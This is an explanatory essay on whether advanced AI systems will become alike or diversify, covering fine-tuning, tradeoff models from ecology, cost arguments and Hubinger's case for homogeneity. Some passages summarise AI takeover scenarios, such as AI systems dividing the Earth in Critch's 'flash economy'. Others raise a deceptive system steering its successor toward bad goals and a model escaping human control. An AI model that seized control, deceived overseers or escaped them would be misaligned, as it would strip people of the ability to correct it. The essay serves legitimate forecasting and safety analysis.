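# Will advanced AI systems become alike or diversify?

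## What it means for AI systems to be alike or different

People who study the future of artificial intelligence disagree about whether advanced AI systems will end up much the same or will differ according to the environments their makers build them for. An environment here means the situations and problems a system faces and how often it faces each one. Researchers call a population of systems *homogeneous* when its members are alike and *heterogeneous* when they differ. The dispute covers both today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and future systems that could do most of the work people do now.

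Whether AI systems become alike or diversify matters for safety. If nearly all the systems in use descend from one design, a flaw that testers missed in the original is probably in all the others, and it may surface everywhere at about the same time. If the systems differ, some may lack the flaw, and people can use those to check or replace the faulty ones. But systems with different aims may come into conflict with one another or with people. Similarity also matters in ordinary use. A hospital that asks a second AI system to check a diagnosis gains very little if both systems misdiagnose the same patients.

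### From one trained model to many products

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Nearly all current systems are neural networks, in which the weights determine how strongly simple calculating units affect one another. Training a language model starts from random weights. The training program gives the network a passage of text without its next word, compares the network's prediction with the actual next word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand, and two training runs with identical code can produce different weights if they start from different random numbers or process the data in a different order.

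A developer can train one *base model* (many papers say "foundation model") on broad data, then adapt it to many tasks with a small amount of extra computing. This takes less computing than training a separate model from scratch for every task. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay that revisits Eric Drexler's forecast of an economy full of narrow AI services ("comprehensive AI services", or CAIS), explains why separate training stopped making sense. It was tolerable while computing budgets were tiny, as most were in 2018, but it is extremely wasteful when adequate performance takes 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

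Developers can adapt a base model in several ways, only some of which change its weights. *Fine-tuning* changes them by training the model further on narrower data or for a narrower purpose. A developer can also leave the weights alone and write standing instructions, which the model receives before every message from a user, or connect the model to tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a company's customer records. A law firm's drafting assistant and a shop's complaints desk can therefore look like unrelated products while running on the same weights.

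Much of the disagreement about whether AI systems will become alike or diversify comes from differing views of how much fine-tuning changes a model. On one view, a sufficiently general base model can already do every task anyone will want from it, and fine-tuning only directs it to a particular job, so whatever aims the base model has will carry over to every product made from it. On the opposite view, enough fine-tuning produces more or less a different model. People who hold the first view will count a thousand products fine-tuned from one base model as one system in a thousand settings, while people who hold the second may count them as a thousand systems.

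A model's weights are a file, so whoever holds the file can run it on many machines at once. Each running instance is a *copy* of the same trained model. Copies are as alike in design as two systems can be, but they may behave differently because each has its own user, documents and conversation. Many chat products also pick each word partly at random, so two copies may give different answers to the same question.

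### Five respects in which systems can be alike

Whether AI systems will be alike depends on the respect in which they are compared, and an argument can easily shift from one respect to another without anyone noticing. For example, someone might argue that organisations will copy training methods that have already worked, so their systems will be alike in method, and therefore also in *alignment*, meaning how far their goals match what people intended. They might add that this likeness in alignment will last, because each generation of systems will help to build the next.

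The middle step is the weak one. Copying and cost are reasons to expect developers to use similar methods, but not to fine-tune on the same data, which will surely differ between, say, a medical adviser and a trading program. If goals depend heavily on fine-tuning, two systems could share a method and still differ in alignment. Even if this argument fails, systems may be alike in alignment because developers everywhere work hard at it and succeed, whatever methods they use. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when one developer is careless.

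Five respects cover most of what people in this debate mean by likeness.

AI systems can be alike or different in their *learning method*, which consists of the network's layout, the objective it is trained to meet, and the procedure that adjusts its weights. Each method has an *inductive bias*, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one explanation of its data to another. Systems with similar methods can still differ enormously in other ways. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that produces prose, and AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, are both neural networks whose weights came from repeated small corrections, but neither could do the other's task.

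Systems can also be alike in their *internal representations*, the patterns of numbers they use to encode inputs. These numbers need not match between models, because shuffling the units inside a network, along with their connections, doesn't change its outputs. Researchers can instead compare how each model relates inputs to one another. If two models both encode "wolf" close to "dog" and far from "teapot", and their relations also match across a great many other inputs, then they represent those inputs alike.

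A system's *profile of abilities* is its set of scores, one for each kind of problem. Two systems can have the same average score but different profiles. If one is strong in mathematics and weak in translation, and the other has the opposite strengths, a buyer who needs a translator will not treat them as interchangeable. A *generalist* is a system built to do well on many kinds of problem, and a *specialist* is one built to do well on few.

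*Errors and answers* are a separate matter from abilities, as a small invented example shows. Two models sit the same exam of 100 questions and each gets 80 right. In score they are identical. If their mistakes fell independently of each other, chance would put about four questions (20% of 20) in both sets of wrong answers. If the two models in fact share 18 wrong answers, they have *correlated errors*, mistakes on the same items more often than chance predicts, and asking both of them is barely better than asking one. Two models that share only four are alike in score and different in errors. (Real comparisons need more care than this, since some questions are hard for everyone, and that alone will raise the overlap.)

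Where the answers are numbers, statistics offers an exact measure. Suppose a developer trains the same design many times, on fresh samples of data and from fresh random starting points. Write f(x) for the prediction that one of the resulting models makes at input x, and m(x) for the average prediction of them all. Then

variance at x = average of (f(x) − m(x))²

and the expected squared error of a model at x splits into parts:

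expected squared error = (m(x) − true value)² + variance + noise in the data.

The bias is the gap between the average prediction m(x) and the true value. When the variance is near zero, every training run gives nearly the same prediction, so the models are homogeneous in their answers at x. If the bias is also large, they are all wrong by nearly the same amount. No particular value of the variance marks where models stop being "the same". A small difference might be negligible, or it might fall on the cases people care about, and an average over ordinary test questions will not show which.

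The last respect is *goals*, the outcomes that a system acts to bring about, which are harder to determine than scores. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven published accounts of how AI systems might take control from people. It separates the objective that developers use in training from the objective that the trained system actually has, by analogy with human evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced creatures who care about many other things. Two systems with the same training objective might therefore end up with different goals, though whether they would is also disputed. If training goes wrong more or less at random, each run could produce a different unintended goal. If the inductive bias of the training method instead favours certain simple substitutes for the intended goal, separate runs should keep arriving at the same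 wrong one.

Copies of the same AI system can have different goals. Suppose two buyers are bidding for one house, and each has an assistant with the same weights and the same instruction, "Get my user the house at the lowest price." The assistants are opponents because "my user" refers to a different person for each. A preference that refers to oneself or one's own user is an *indexical preference*. Humans have such preferences too, and they quarrel over land and money that each wants for himself, even though their bodies and brains are very similar.

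A claim that AI systems are alike means little unless we know which systems it covers. The Spitfire, the Messerschmitt 109 and the Zero, fighter planes on different sides of the Second World War, were all single-engined metal monoplanes. Their differences mattered a great deal to pilots, but they were nearly the same machine compared with a balloon or a lorry. Similarly, rival chat models may be close to identical while AI systems as a whole, including protein predictors and warehouse robots, remain very mixed. We also need to know whether the claim is about systems in use at the same time or about successive generations, because all the systems in use in any given year could be of one kind and still be quite different from those in use ten years later.

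### The number of actors is a separate question

Discussions of AI and power often ask whether one actor will dominate or many will share control. An actor here is whoever decides what the systems are used for, whether a company, a government, or conceivably an AI system operating on its own. The number of actors does not determine how many kinds of AI there are. Hundreds of companies and several rival states could all run near-identical systems because they licensed the same model or followed the same published recipe. A single company could also control every important system and still run very different ones for chemistry, conversation and factory work.

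In their list of the ways scenarios can vary, Clarke and Martin separate whether one AI system takes over or many do from how similar the systems are (in learning algorithms, fine-tuning data, alignment and so on). They also list the speed of progress separately, and gradual progress among many competitors could still produce systems that are nearly all the same. The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" can be confusing because they may refer to the number of organisations, the number of AI systems, or the number of distinct sets of values, in which case a million copies with the same values would count as one pole.

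Clarke and Martin describe a scenario by the researcher Andrew Critch, the "flash economy", that shows how these distinctions combine. Several AI systems become far more capable than people within a few months, slowly enough for the capabilities to spread from one system to another. Each takes charge of a large share of an industry, such as construction, electricity or telecommunications, and each has roughly the same objective, to maximise production and exchange within its own sector. The systems then agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped regions to avoid fighting. This scenario has many actors, whose goals have the same form and whose abilities are probably close. They still need a treaty, presumably because each system's goal concerns a different sector.

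One position is that AI systems will remain diverse because, with fixed resources, improving one ability weakens another (a *tradeoff*), and the best balance depends on the environment. The opposing position is that advanced systems will be much the same because training a new one costs so much that most organisations will use, copy or lightly adapt one that already works. A compromise is that systems will share a learning method, and perhaps a base model, but differ in the fine-tuning that fits them to their work.

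## The case for lasting diversity: the best design depends on the environment

In 2017 *Wired* founding editor Kevin Kelly, neuroscientist Erik Hoel, and AI researcher François Chollet separately objected to the forecast that some AI system would soon surpass people at everything. All three thought that a mind is intelligent only relative to certain problems and surroundings. If they were right, no AI system can be best everywhere, and people will go on building many kinds. In 2026 a group including neural network pioneer Yann LeCun defended a similar view as advice about which systems to build.

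The 2017 essays are mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every ability, and lasting diversity is more or less a side conclusion. Together with the 2026 paper, they make roughly the following case for diversity.

1. An AI system has many abilities, and no single scale ranks all systems from worse to better.
2. Every system has limited resources (computing, memory, energy), so whatever it spends on one ability it cannot spend on another.
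3. Environments differ in which problems come up and how often.
4. The best division of resources therefore differs between environments, and a system that suits one will lose elsewhere to a rival that fits better.
5. Buyers and developers keep the systems that do best in their own environment and drop the rest.
6. So many designs will stay in use for as long as environments differ.

This argument is about differences in what systems are good at. It gives no reason to expect that systems will have different goals, or that two of them will make different mistakes on problems they both handle.

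### Who argues for what

Kelly's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) is a source for the first two premises. Kelly objects to graphs that rank minds along a single line, from a small animal to a genius to future AI. Squirrels can remember for years where they left several thousand acorns, which no person can do, yet hardly anyone would place squirrels above people on the line. He thinks designers of minds face the same limits as other engineers ("You can only have tradeoffs"), so a general-purpose mind would do many things passably but none very well. He expects AI to develop like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago. He lists more than two dozen possible kinds of mind, including a slow one with an enormous memory and one useful only to its owner.

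Premise 1 is easy to accept, but it supports little of the conclusion on its own. Computers have no single scale of quality either, yet a new laptop is better than one from 1990 in speed, storage and screen. One system can be ahead on every scale unless something prevents it, so the argument needs premise 2 to show that something does. A recent philosophy paper, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, draws a more modest conclusion from the many dimensions of intelligence, that a high score on one kind of task and a silly mistake are both poor evidence of how broad a system's abilities are.

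Chollet's essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, puts more weight on surroundings. His own summary, reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, begins "Intelligence is situational", by which he means that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He argues that human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. He doubts that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body, because it comes with built-in expectations of hands, a mouth that sucks, and eyes on a moving head.

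The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that one mind can have specialised parts for some jobs and a general way of learning for the others. People have walked on the Moon, where their ancestors never lived, because it is enough like the Earth for learning from experience to keep working. The part of the brain that controls movement might fail in an octopus's body, but a person at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot, much as people have learned to fly aeroplanes. The reply is convincing about the range of problems a mind can handle, but a mind that can handle many problems could still lose to a specialist on each of them.

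Hoel's 2017 essay, now on The Intrinsic Perspective, asks the reader to imagine an organism that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal famous for its hardiness), multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. No such organism could exist, and Hoel thinks the same holds for minds. He argues that adapting a brain or a network to one thing makes it worse at something else. He calls this a "No Free Lunch principle", after the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern performance over all possible problems, but he prefers not to rest his case on the mathematics. He adds that because environments keep changing, evolution never arrives at a final form, and neither will AI.

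Some of Hoel's evidence is now out of date. He cited the difficulty of getting a network trained on one task to do well at another, and a study by the games researcher Julian Togelius in which no simple game-playing program did well across a set of computer games. He also observed that narrow networks were replacing people, who are generalists. Developers have since moved much narrow work onto adapted versions of general base models. Hoel has added a note to the essay conceding that single systems now do very well at several tasks without the switching between separate modules he had described. He also writes there that he expects AI as general as a human in his lifetime. He still holds the principle and still thinks superintelligence is impossible.

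*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) makes the step about competition most clearly. Species and firms that fall below some threshold of performance disappear, and the paper predicts the same for AI models that cost too much or make too many errors for the domain they serve. It also argues that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has, in the limit, none left for any of them, and will lose to one that concentrates the same energy on a few. That rules out a system that is good at literally everything, but not necessarily one that is good at everything people will pay for, since those tasks are finite in number and overlap a great deal.

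Their argument from planning is better. In the worst case, planning a sequence of actions in an arbitrary environment takes an unmanageable amount of computation. A planner that only deals with warehouses, for example, can use their regularities to avoid most of that computation.

In the history of AI, methods that gain from more computing have tended to beat methods that depend on experts' knowledge of a subject, a pattern researchers call "the bitter lesson". Goldfeder and colleagues accept this pattern but deny that it favours general systems. They argue that developers may soon need to know very little about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but that the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins.

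But their positive proposal, to judge a system by how quickly it learns new and useful skills, fits poorly with lasting diversity. If one learner acquired every useful skill fastest, everybody would have a strong reason to use it, and the resulting systems would have different abilities but share a learning method. The group rejects the idea of one architecture for everything, arguing that the evolution of AI would halt once somebody found it. This is a weak reason to reject the idea, since an unwelcome halt could still happen.

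### One unit of resources and two skills

How much a generalist loses depends on how performance grows with resources, and a small invented example makes this exact. A developer has one unit of resources, gives a share x to skill A and the remaining 1 − x to skill B, and gets performance equal to the square root of each share. The first bit of effort then helps a lot and later bits help less. If A-problems make up a fraction p of the environment, the system's average score is

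score = p√x + (1 − p)√(1 − x).

The best division is the one at which a little more for A gains exactly as much as it costs in B. Setting the slope of the score to zero gives

best x = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), with a score of √(p² + (1 − p)²).

Where A-problems make up 80% of the environment, the best x is about 0.94, which scores 0.825. An even split scores 0.707 there and in every other environment. Where B-problems make up 80%, the design with x at 0.94 scores only 0.388. So each environment has its own best design, as premise 4 requires.

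The generalist's handicap is modest, however. With 1.36 units split evenly, it matches each specialist in that specialist's own environment, since √0.68 is also 0.825. How much the extra 36% matters depends on whether the resource is used once or for every answer. If the resource is training, which happens once, one generalist needs 1.36 units, while two specialists need 2 units in total. If it is the computing used for each answer, a customer with mostly A-problems uses 36% more than necessary every time. The handicap also shrinks quickly as environments become less extreme. Where A-problems make up 60%, the best possible design with 1 unit scores 0.721, and an even split scores only about 2% less.

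If we replace the square roots with squares, half the resources give a quarter of the performance, as might happen with a skill that is nearly useless until someone has mastered it. The score becomes px² + (1 − p)(1 − x)², which is a U-shaped curve when plotted against x, so the best division always puts everything on A or everything on B.

| Design | 80% A-problems | Half A, half B | 80% B-problems |
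|---|---|---|---|
| Square roots: 0.94 to A | 0.825 | 0.606 | 0.388 |
| Square roots: even split | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Squares: everything to A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Squares: even split | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With squares, the even split does much worse than a specialist in a mixed environment, and in nearly every other environment too. It beats only a specialist whose problems almost never come up. With square roots, the best design changes gradually as the environment does, so we would expect a range of slightly different systems. With squares, the best design jumps from all-A to all-B as p passes one half, so we would expect two distinct kinds of system.

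### Levins and the shape of the tradeoff

The ecologist Richard Levins found the general rule behind this example in the 1960s, while studying why some species use many habitats and others only a few. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins 1966) describes his method, a graph whose two axes show how well an organism does in habitat 1 and in habitat 2. Each possible type of organism is a point on the graph, and together the points form the *fitness set*. The outer edge of this set is the frontier of the tradeoff.

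The worked example has two such frontiers, both running from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The curve bulges outwards through (0.71, 0.71) with square roots and sags inwards through (0.25, 0.25) with squares. Points on the straight line between the two ends represent populations that mix the two pure specialists, with the midpoint at (0.5, 0.5). A single intermediate type beats any mixture if the frontier bulges beyond this line, while specialists win if it sags below. Visher and Boots (2020), in *The problem of mediocre generalists*, report the same test from models of parasites with two hosts, in which specialists evolve when a generalist would be less than half as fit on each host as that host's specialist.

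In Levins's model, whether the edge bulges or sags depends on how much the two habitats differ compared with how much variation a single individual can tolerate. The edge bulges when the habitats are similar and begins to sag as they diverge. Applied to AI, this would mean that a single system should handle letters in English and French, while the case for specialists is strongest for jobs as different as predicting protein shapes and folding laundry. It also means that a design that tolerates more variation can make a sagging edge bulge without any change in the jobs.

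The model raises a problem for premise 6. Levins finds that if the frontier sags and every organism meets both habitats in the same proportions, the whole population specialises in the more common habitat, so it does not diversify. Similarly, if most of the demand for AI came from office work, every developer might build an office specialist and the systems would be nearly the same. A sagging frontier produces lasting variety only with something more, such as separate customers with separate environments.

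Change over time can also produce variety. When habitats alternate between generations, a lineage's growth is the *product* of its results in each generation, so one disastrous year can wipe it out. Suppose that 80% of years are A-years in the version with squares. An all-A population scores zero in the first B-year and dies out. The best single design puts 0.8 of its resources into A and grows by a factor of 0.368 per year, while a population of 80% A-specialists and 20% B-specialists grows by a factor of 0.606. (Both figures are below 1 only because of the units.) Levins concludes that uncertainty favours breadth, which a population can get either from flexible individuals or from a mixture of types. Hoel had assumed that generality is a greater disadvantage in a more changeable world, but in Levins's model it can become an advantage. How far this applies to AI depends on whether losses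 compound. They do for a trading firm that one bad month could bankrupt, but an ordinary average is the better guide for a translation service that simply has a poor week.

Levins got similar results from two other models with different simplifications. However, as Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz (2004) point out in *Adaptive Walks on Changing Landscapes*, his method assumes that the value of a design does not depend on how many others share it. In markets it does, because the tenth translation system earns less than the first system for some neglected trade. Adding this dependence tends to help diversity. *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* describes simulated populations that split into specialists living side by side, because rare types had an advantage. The split required tradeoffs, and their severity largely determined how specialised the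 types became. *Species matter for predicting the functioning of evolving microbial communities* describes a simulation very close to the worked example, in which microbes divide resources between enzymes and each share's yield is that share raised to a power. With a power above 1, populations that started as specialists stayed that way.

### How far away the frontier is

All of this assumes that designs are already on the frontier. A design below the frontier can improve at everything at once. If poor engineering wastes half of the developer's one unit, the even split scores √0.25 = 0.5 on each skill. Eliminating that waste raises both scores to 0.707.

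In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, the blogger Kaura grants that nothing can be best at everything, but sees no reason to think human minds are near the limit. Many of the constraints on human brains come from the body. A bigger brain would use more energy, give off more heat and have trouble fitting through the birth canal. Smaller neurons would shorten the distances that signals travel, but ours are already close to the size at which they start misfiring at random. Data centres have much looser limits on power and heat. Human minds must also put effort into things like staying popular in a group, so a machine can give up many abilities before it must lose a useful one.

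Kaura also uses Hoel's idea of a superorganism to argue against him, because humanity as a whole is roughly one. People can live or extract resources almost anywhere on Earth, and they could clear the tardigrades from a square kilometre if they wanted to. The example supports both sides, since people do this by dividing the labour among engineers, farmers and miners with very different training and tools.

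Kaura also argues that mental abilities mostly go together. People with good memories tend to reason well too, whereas a strict tradeoff would seem to imply that they reason worse. Visher and Boots report that tradeoffs in biology are also "far from universally observed", and that a virus's success on one host may correlate with failure on another, with success, or with neither. *Field-based insights to the evolution of specialization*, a field study of two related plants, found no tradeoffs in either the generalist species or the specialist one, and the strains that did well in one setting also did well in others.

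This evidence is weaker than it looks, because individuals may differ in how much they have to divide. If some people in the worked example have two units and others have one, and each person splits them roughly evenly, people with higher A-scores will tend to have higher B-scores even though everyone faces a tradeoff. But the evidence still counts against Hoel's suggestion that a gain in one environment may always bring a loss in the others.

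A machine might also reassign its resources for each problem as it arrives, whereas a person can do little to become less attentive and more creative for an hour. Suppose the generalist can move 36% of its unit to whichever skill it needs, with the rest split evenly. Each problem then gets 0.68 of a unit, and the generalist equals each fixed specialist in its home environment. If it can move half, it scores 0.866 everywhere and beats them both. A real system can reassign the computing it spends on an answer, but it mostly can't reassign the knowledge stored in its weights between rounds of training.

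MIRI's reply to Chollet uses coin prediction to show how a general method can do almost as well as a specialized one. One rule for predicting a biased coin always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, starts at one half and, after M heads and N tails, gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). If the coin's true rate of heads is 0.73, the fixed rule is exactly right from the start, but Laplace's rule gets close within a couple of hundred throws. If the true rate is 0.07, the fixed rule stays badly wrong, while Laplace's rule gets close to that rate too. MIRI notes that the fixed rule's early advantage matters only if the first few throws are very important. Early attempts are that important in some work, such as surgery, where a system can't learn by making mistakes on patients.

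### What the diversity side can answer

Defenders of diversity can accept that today's systems are short of the frontier and reply that competition will bring them to it. Visher and Boots describe an experiment in which generalists adapted as quickly as specialists at first but fell behind later. Work on yeast suggests this is because many strains lie below the frontier, where a mutation can help with everything, and the tradeoff takes over once they reach it. On this view, we should expect new AI models to improve at nearly everything during an early phase, and those improvements are little evidence of what happens later. But the argument doesn't predict when the early phase will end. If shared improvements keep coming for decades, the systems of those decades could all be generalists.

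Specialists can also use whatever makes generalists better. With R units of resources instead of one, the even split scores 0.707√R and the home specialist scores 0.825√R, so the generalist stays 14% behind however large R is. If both can move half of their resources, the generalist scores 0.866 and the A-specialist scores 0.941 at home, which narrows the gap to 8%.

These figures assume that performance can keep rising, but many tasks have a ceiling. If 1 is a perfect score, a generalist with 2 units is perfect at both skills and no specialist can beat it. Once a spell-checker catches every mistake, for example, buyers gain nothing from a better one. But in a contest such as trading or computer security, success depends on the margin over an opponent, and a lead of a few per cent may decide the outcome. Specialists are therefore likely to last longest where AI systems compete with one another.

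Generality might be a disadvantage even if no tradeoff exists. Biologists have proposed that a generalist species slowly deteriorates because each generation lives in only one of its habitats, so natural selection doesn't remove mutations that are harmful only in the others. A general AI product could deteriorate similarly if its developer tests it mainly on what most customers do and doesn't fix faults in rarer uses. A bridge designer might therefore want a system made for bridges, though careful testing of the general product could remove that reason.

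One of Kaura's readers gave a deeper answer, that intelligence may have no simple general core and any capable mind may be a large bundle of partly specialised subsystems. Progress would then come piece by piece, no one bundle would suit all uses, and there would be many different AIs. But a developer can put the whole bundle into one product. Goldfeder and colleagues say that a general system might equal a specialist if it contains specialised parts and sends each question to the right one. A company could sell one such system to a hospital, a laundry and a bank, and all three would be running the same AI, however varied its parts.

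## The case that AI systems will be much the same: cost and copying

A company that serves a hospital, a laundry and a bank with one AI system pays for one training run instead of three. Because of such savings, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, predicted in 2020 that the systems in use as AI becomes very capable would be much alike in structure and alignment, even if progress was gradual and many organisations ran their own AI. He thought researchers had neglected the question of how alike AI systems will be, which affects how easily the systems could coordinate with one another.

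### Hubinger's five reasons

Hubinger starts from the fact that training a system costs far more than running it. If a training run occupies 10,000 machines for three months and one copy of the finished system needs ten machines, the same machines can run 1,000 copies on the day training ends. A new system for each application would need its own training run, so Hubinger expects the developer to deploy copies everywhere, with some fine-tuning. He expects this even in an economy of many narrow AI services like the one Drexler forecast, because most new services would be fine-tuned versions of old ones.

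Other organisations must then either train a rival or pay for access to the existing system. If training is expensive enough, most will buy or license a copy.

A few developers will build their own AI anyway. For instance, a government may not want its security to depend on another country's AI. Hubinger expects these developers to work in much the same way as the leader, because a failed training run would cost them so much that a proven method is the safest choice. Even a developer that likes risk will start from the same earlier research. One reader objected that a follower might copy what makes the system capable but skip what makes it safe, if the safety work costs extra. Hubinger replied that anybody building an AI system will want it to be aligned, and that reusing the leader's alignment method is the easiest way to get there. His reply assumes that the follower can find out what the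 leader did.

Hubinger also expects the similarity to last, because AI systems will help build their successors. A well-aligned system that is reasonably good at alignment work should lead to a well-aligned successor, while a deceptive one could steer its successor towards the same bad goals. If developers make the new system by training the old one further, it will probably keep even more of the old one's character.

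Inheritance from one generation to the next keeps a single line of systems alike, but it doesn't make two lines resemble each other. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of keeping a given property of its predecessor. After ten generations, the chance that one line has kept the property throughout is about 60%, and the chance that two separate lines both have is about 36%. So the argument for similarity is strongest if all the important systems descend from one ancestor.

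Hubinger's remaining reason concerns latecomers, the small and reckless groups that will eventually be able to afford to train the equivalent of the first advanced system. He grants that these groups may do things differently, but expects the leading systems to be so far ahead by then that theirs can't do catastrophic harm.

Only the argument about successors is directly about alignment. Copying and licensing spread the same weights, and imitation spreads methods.

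### When the saving outweighs the extra cost

A general system saves on training but may cost more per use, like the generalist that needed 1.36 units to match a specialist using one. Whether it costs less overall depends on how much it is used.

Suppose that a general model already exists and an insurer wants AI to assess claims. It has three options, with invented prices. It can use the general model as it is, at 1.36 cents per answer. It can fine-tune the model for $1 million, which we'll assume removes half the extra running cost and brings an answer down to 1.18 cents. Or it can train a specialist from scratch for $100 million, which then costs 1 cent per answer. For q answers over the model's working life, the costs in dollars are

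general model: 0.0136q

fine-tuned model: 1,000,000 + 0.0118q

specialist: 100,000,000 + 0.01q.

The extra training pays for itself once the number of answers times the saving per answer exceeds its cost. Fine-tuning becomes worthwhile at about 560 million answers (1,000,000 / 0.0018), and a specialist costs less overall than the fine-tuned model only above 55 billion (99,000,000 / 0.0018).

| Answers over the model's life | General model | Fine-tuned model | Specialist from scratch |
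|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $1.4 million | $2.2 million | $101 million |
| 10 billion | $136 million | $119 million | $200 million |
| 100 billion | $1,360 million | $1,181 million | $1,100 million |

At these prices, most trades would share a base model, and only the very largest would have a design of their own. Fine-tuning is a large part of the reason. Without it, a specialist model would pay for itself after 28 billion answers, about half as many as with it.

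The example also shows a gap in Hubinger's first step. He compares the cost of training with the cost of running one copy, but the choice of design depends on the cost of running all the copies together. If copies are cheap, people will run many of them, and saving a third of a cent per answer can add up to more than the cost of a training run.

Fast progress in general models, however, gives a specialized model less time to reach 55 billion answers. It must give about 150 million answers a day if it stays useful for a year, or 300 million if a new general model overtakes it after six months. We should therefore expect more sharing of base models while general models improve quickly, and more separate designs if improvement slows.

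The price of a licence also matters, because the seller sets the markup over its running costs. If it adds one cent to each answer, a customer that needs 10 billion answers pays an extra $100 million, enough to pay for a training run at these prices. Buying is cheaper for an ordinary firm, but the largest users have a reason to build their own system, and so does anyone who hopes to sell one.

### Fighter planes and atomic bombs

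One early reader of Hubinger's argument supported it with the history of aircraft. The fighters of the Second World War were much alike on every side, and so were those of the First, nearly all fabric-covered biplanes. The reader suggested that very different designs rarely perform almost equally well, so people soon notice which is worse and retire it. Very different equipment met in battle mainly when societies had developed far apart, as when European armies invaded distant lands. Rival AI systems might then differ about as much as the Spitfire and the Messerschmitt did, with one trained on somewhat more Chinese text and the other having 50% more parameters.

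Another reader pointed to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its engineers developed two designs at once because they didn't know which would work better. One fired a piece of uranium into another, and the other squeezed a ball of plutonium. Both worked. The project shows that the serious consequences of failure can lead a developer to try several designs when nobody has yet succeeded. This is consistent with Hubinger's argument, which is about followers, who already know of a method that works.

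A more serious objection is that specialised AI services might vary as widely as vehicles in general, rather than being as alike as fighter planes. The defender of the comparison replied that rivals will still resemble one another overall. If winning takes persuasion, science and engineering, with a different AI for each, every side will need all three. Each side's persuader will then resemble the other's, much as opposing armies, navies and air forces resembled their counterparts in the Second World War.

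I find this convincing for rivals who can build and control whatever kinds of AI they want.

If people knew how to keep a chat model loyal, but not a model trained by trial and error to make money, a money-making model could escape their control when they had no comparable model on their side.

### Whether larger models vary less

A later argument for likeness concerns variance, the scatter among the predictions of separately trained models. In neural networks, variance seems to rise with model size and then fall. Yang and colleagues (2020) and Adlam and Pennington (2020) both found this pattern, and Adlam and Pennington located the peak near the size at which a network can just fit every training example. The traditional view was that variance keeps rising, because a bigger model can fit more of the chance features of its own training data. If variance keeps falling up to the size of the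 largest models, separate training runs of one design should give more and more similar answers as models grow.

However, Lin and Dobriban (2021) found that whether variance falls depends on the ratio of the number of training examples to the number of quantities that describe each one, and that variance keeps rising if this ratio is on the wrong side of a threshold. In Adlam and Pennington's analysis, the part of the variance that comes from the choice of training examples levels off after the peak but doesn't disappear.

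The remaining average variance is small, on the order of 0.001, but an average that small can still include real disagreement on some questions. If every answer is 0 or 1, and the models split evenly on one question in 250 and agree on all the others, the average variance is 0.25/250, or 0.001.

A related theory holds that a network's design favours simple rules even before training. Random weights produce simple relations between input and output far more often than complicated ones, so differences in training procedure might have only minor effects on the result. Both arguments are about training runs that share a design and a task, so they give little reason to expect similar systems from two companies that fine-tune on different data for different customers.

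*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares 18 small language models, trained using three network designs with six random seeds each. The designs were the transformer, which nearly all large language models use, and Mamba and RWKV, which process text differently. Models with the same seed saw the same passages in the same order. The paper also includes existing models, for a total of 1,418 snapshots from different stages of training. The models went through consistent phases of behaviour whatever their design, data or size, which suggests that differences in architecture may matter less than they seem to. But the 18 new models were trained for only 4,000 steps, and the comparison covers how models learn to predict text, before any developer has fine-tuned them for a job.

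### What has happened since 2020

Hubinger was writing about systems more advanced than today's, so events so far can test his mechanisms but can't settle his forecast.

It is doubtful that one early system would supply most of the copies. OpenAI's GPT-4 came closest. For about a year after March 2023, it led the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research organisation Epoch AI's combined measure of what language models can do. No model has led for nearly as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's count of 17 changes of lead between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the middle of 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Some of these changes may be a developer overtaking its own earlier model, so the count doesn't measure the number of rivals. Still, several companies have clearly decided that building their own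 systems was worth the cost.

Their independence is limited. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and always by at least four.

Hubinger did much better on method. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, an analysis based on a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, shows how quickly rivals have followed a new idea. It dates the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, to OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open reasoning model four months later. By contrast, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, with Meta's Llama-3-405B. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it covers use the transformer, with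 small differences in components and layout. Google, for example, adapted Gemini to its own chips.

Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how alike the rest of the recipe is. *Puro-2B* (2026) notes that the makers of widely used model families such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama publish the weights but not the exact training text or its order in training, so an independent group can't reconstruct the original run. This weakens Hubinger's expectation that cautious followers will do exactly what worked, since they can see only part of it. They may have the same architecture but quite different data, or nearly the same data because everyone collects the same public web pages.

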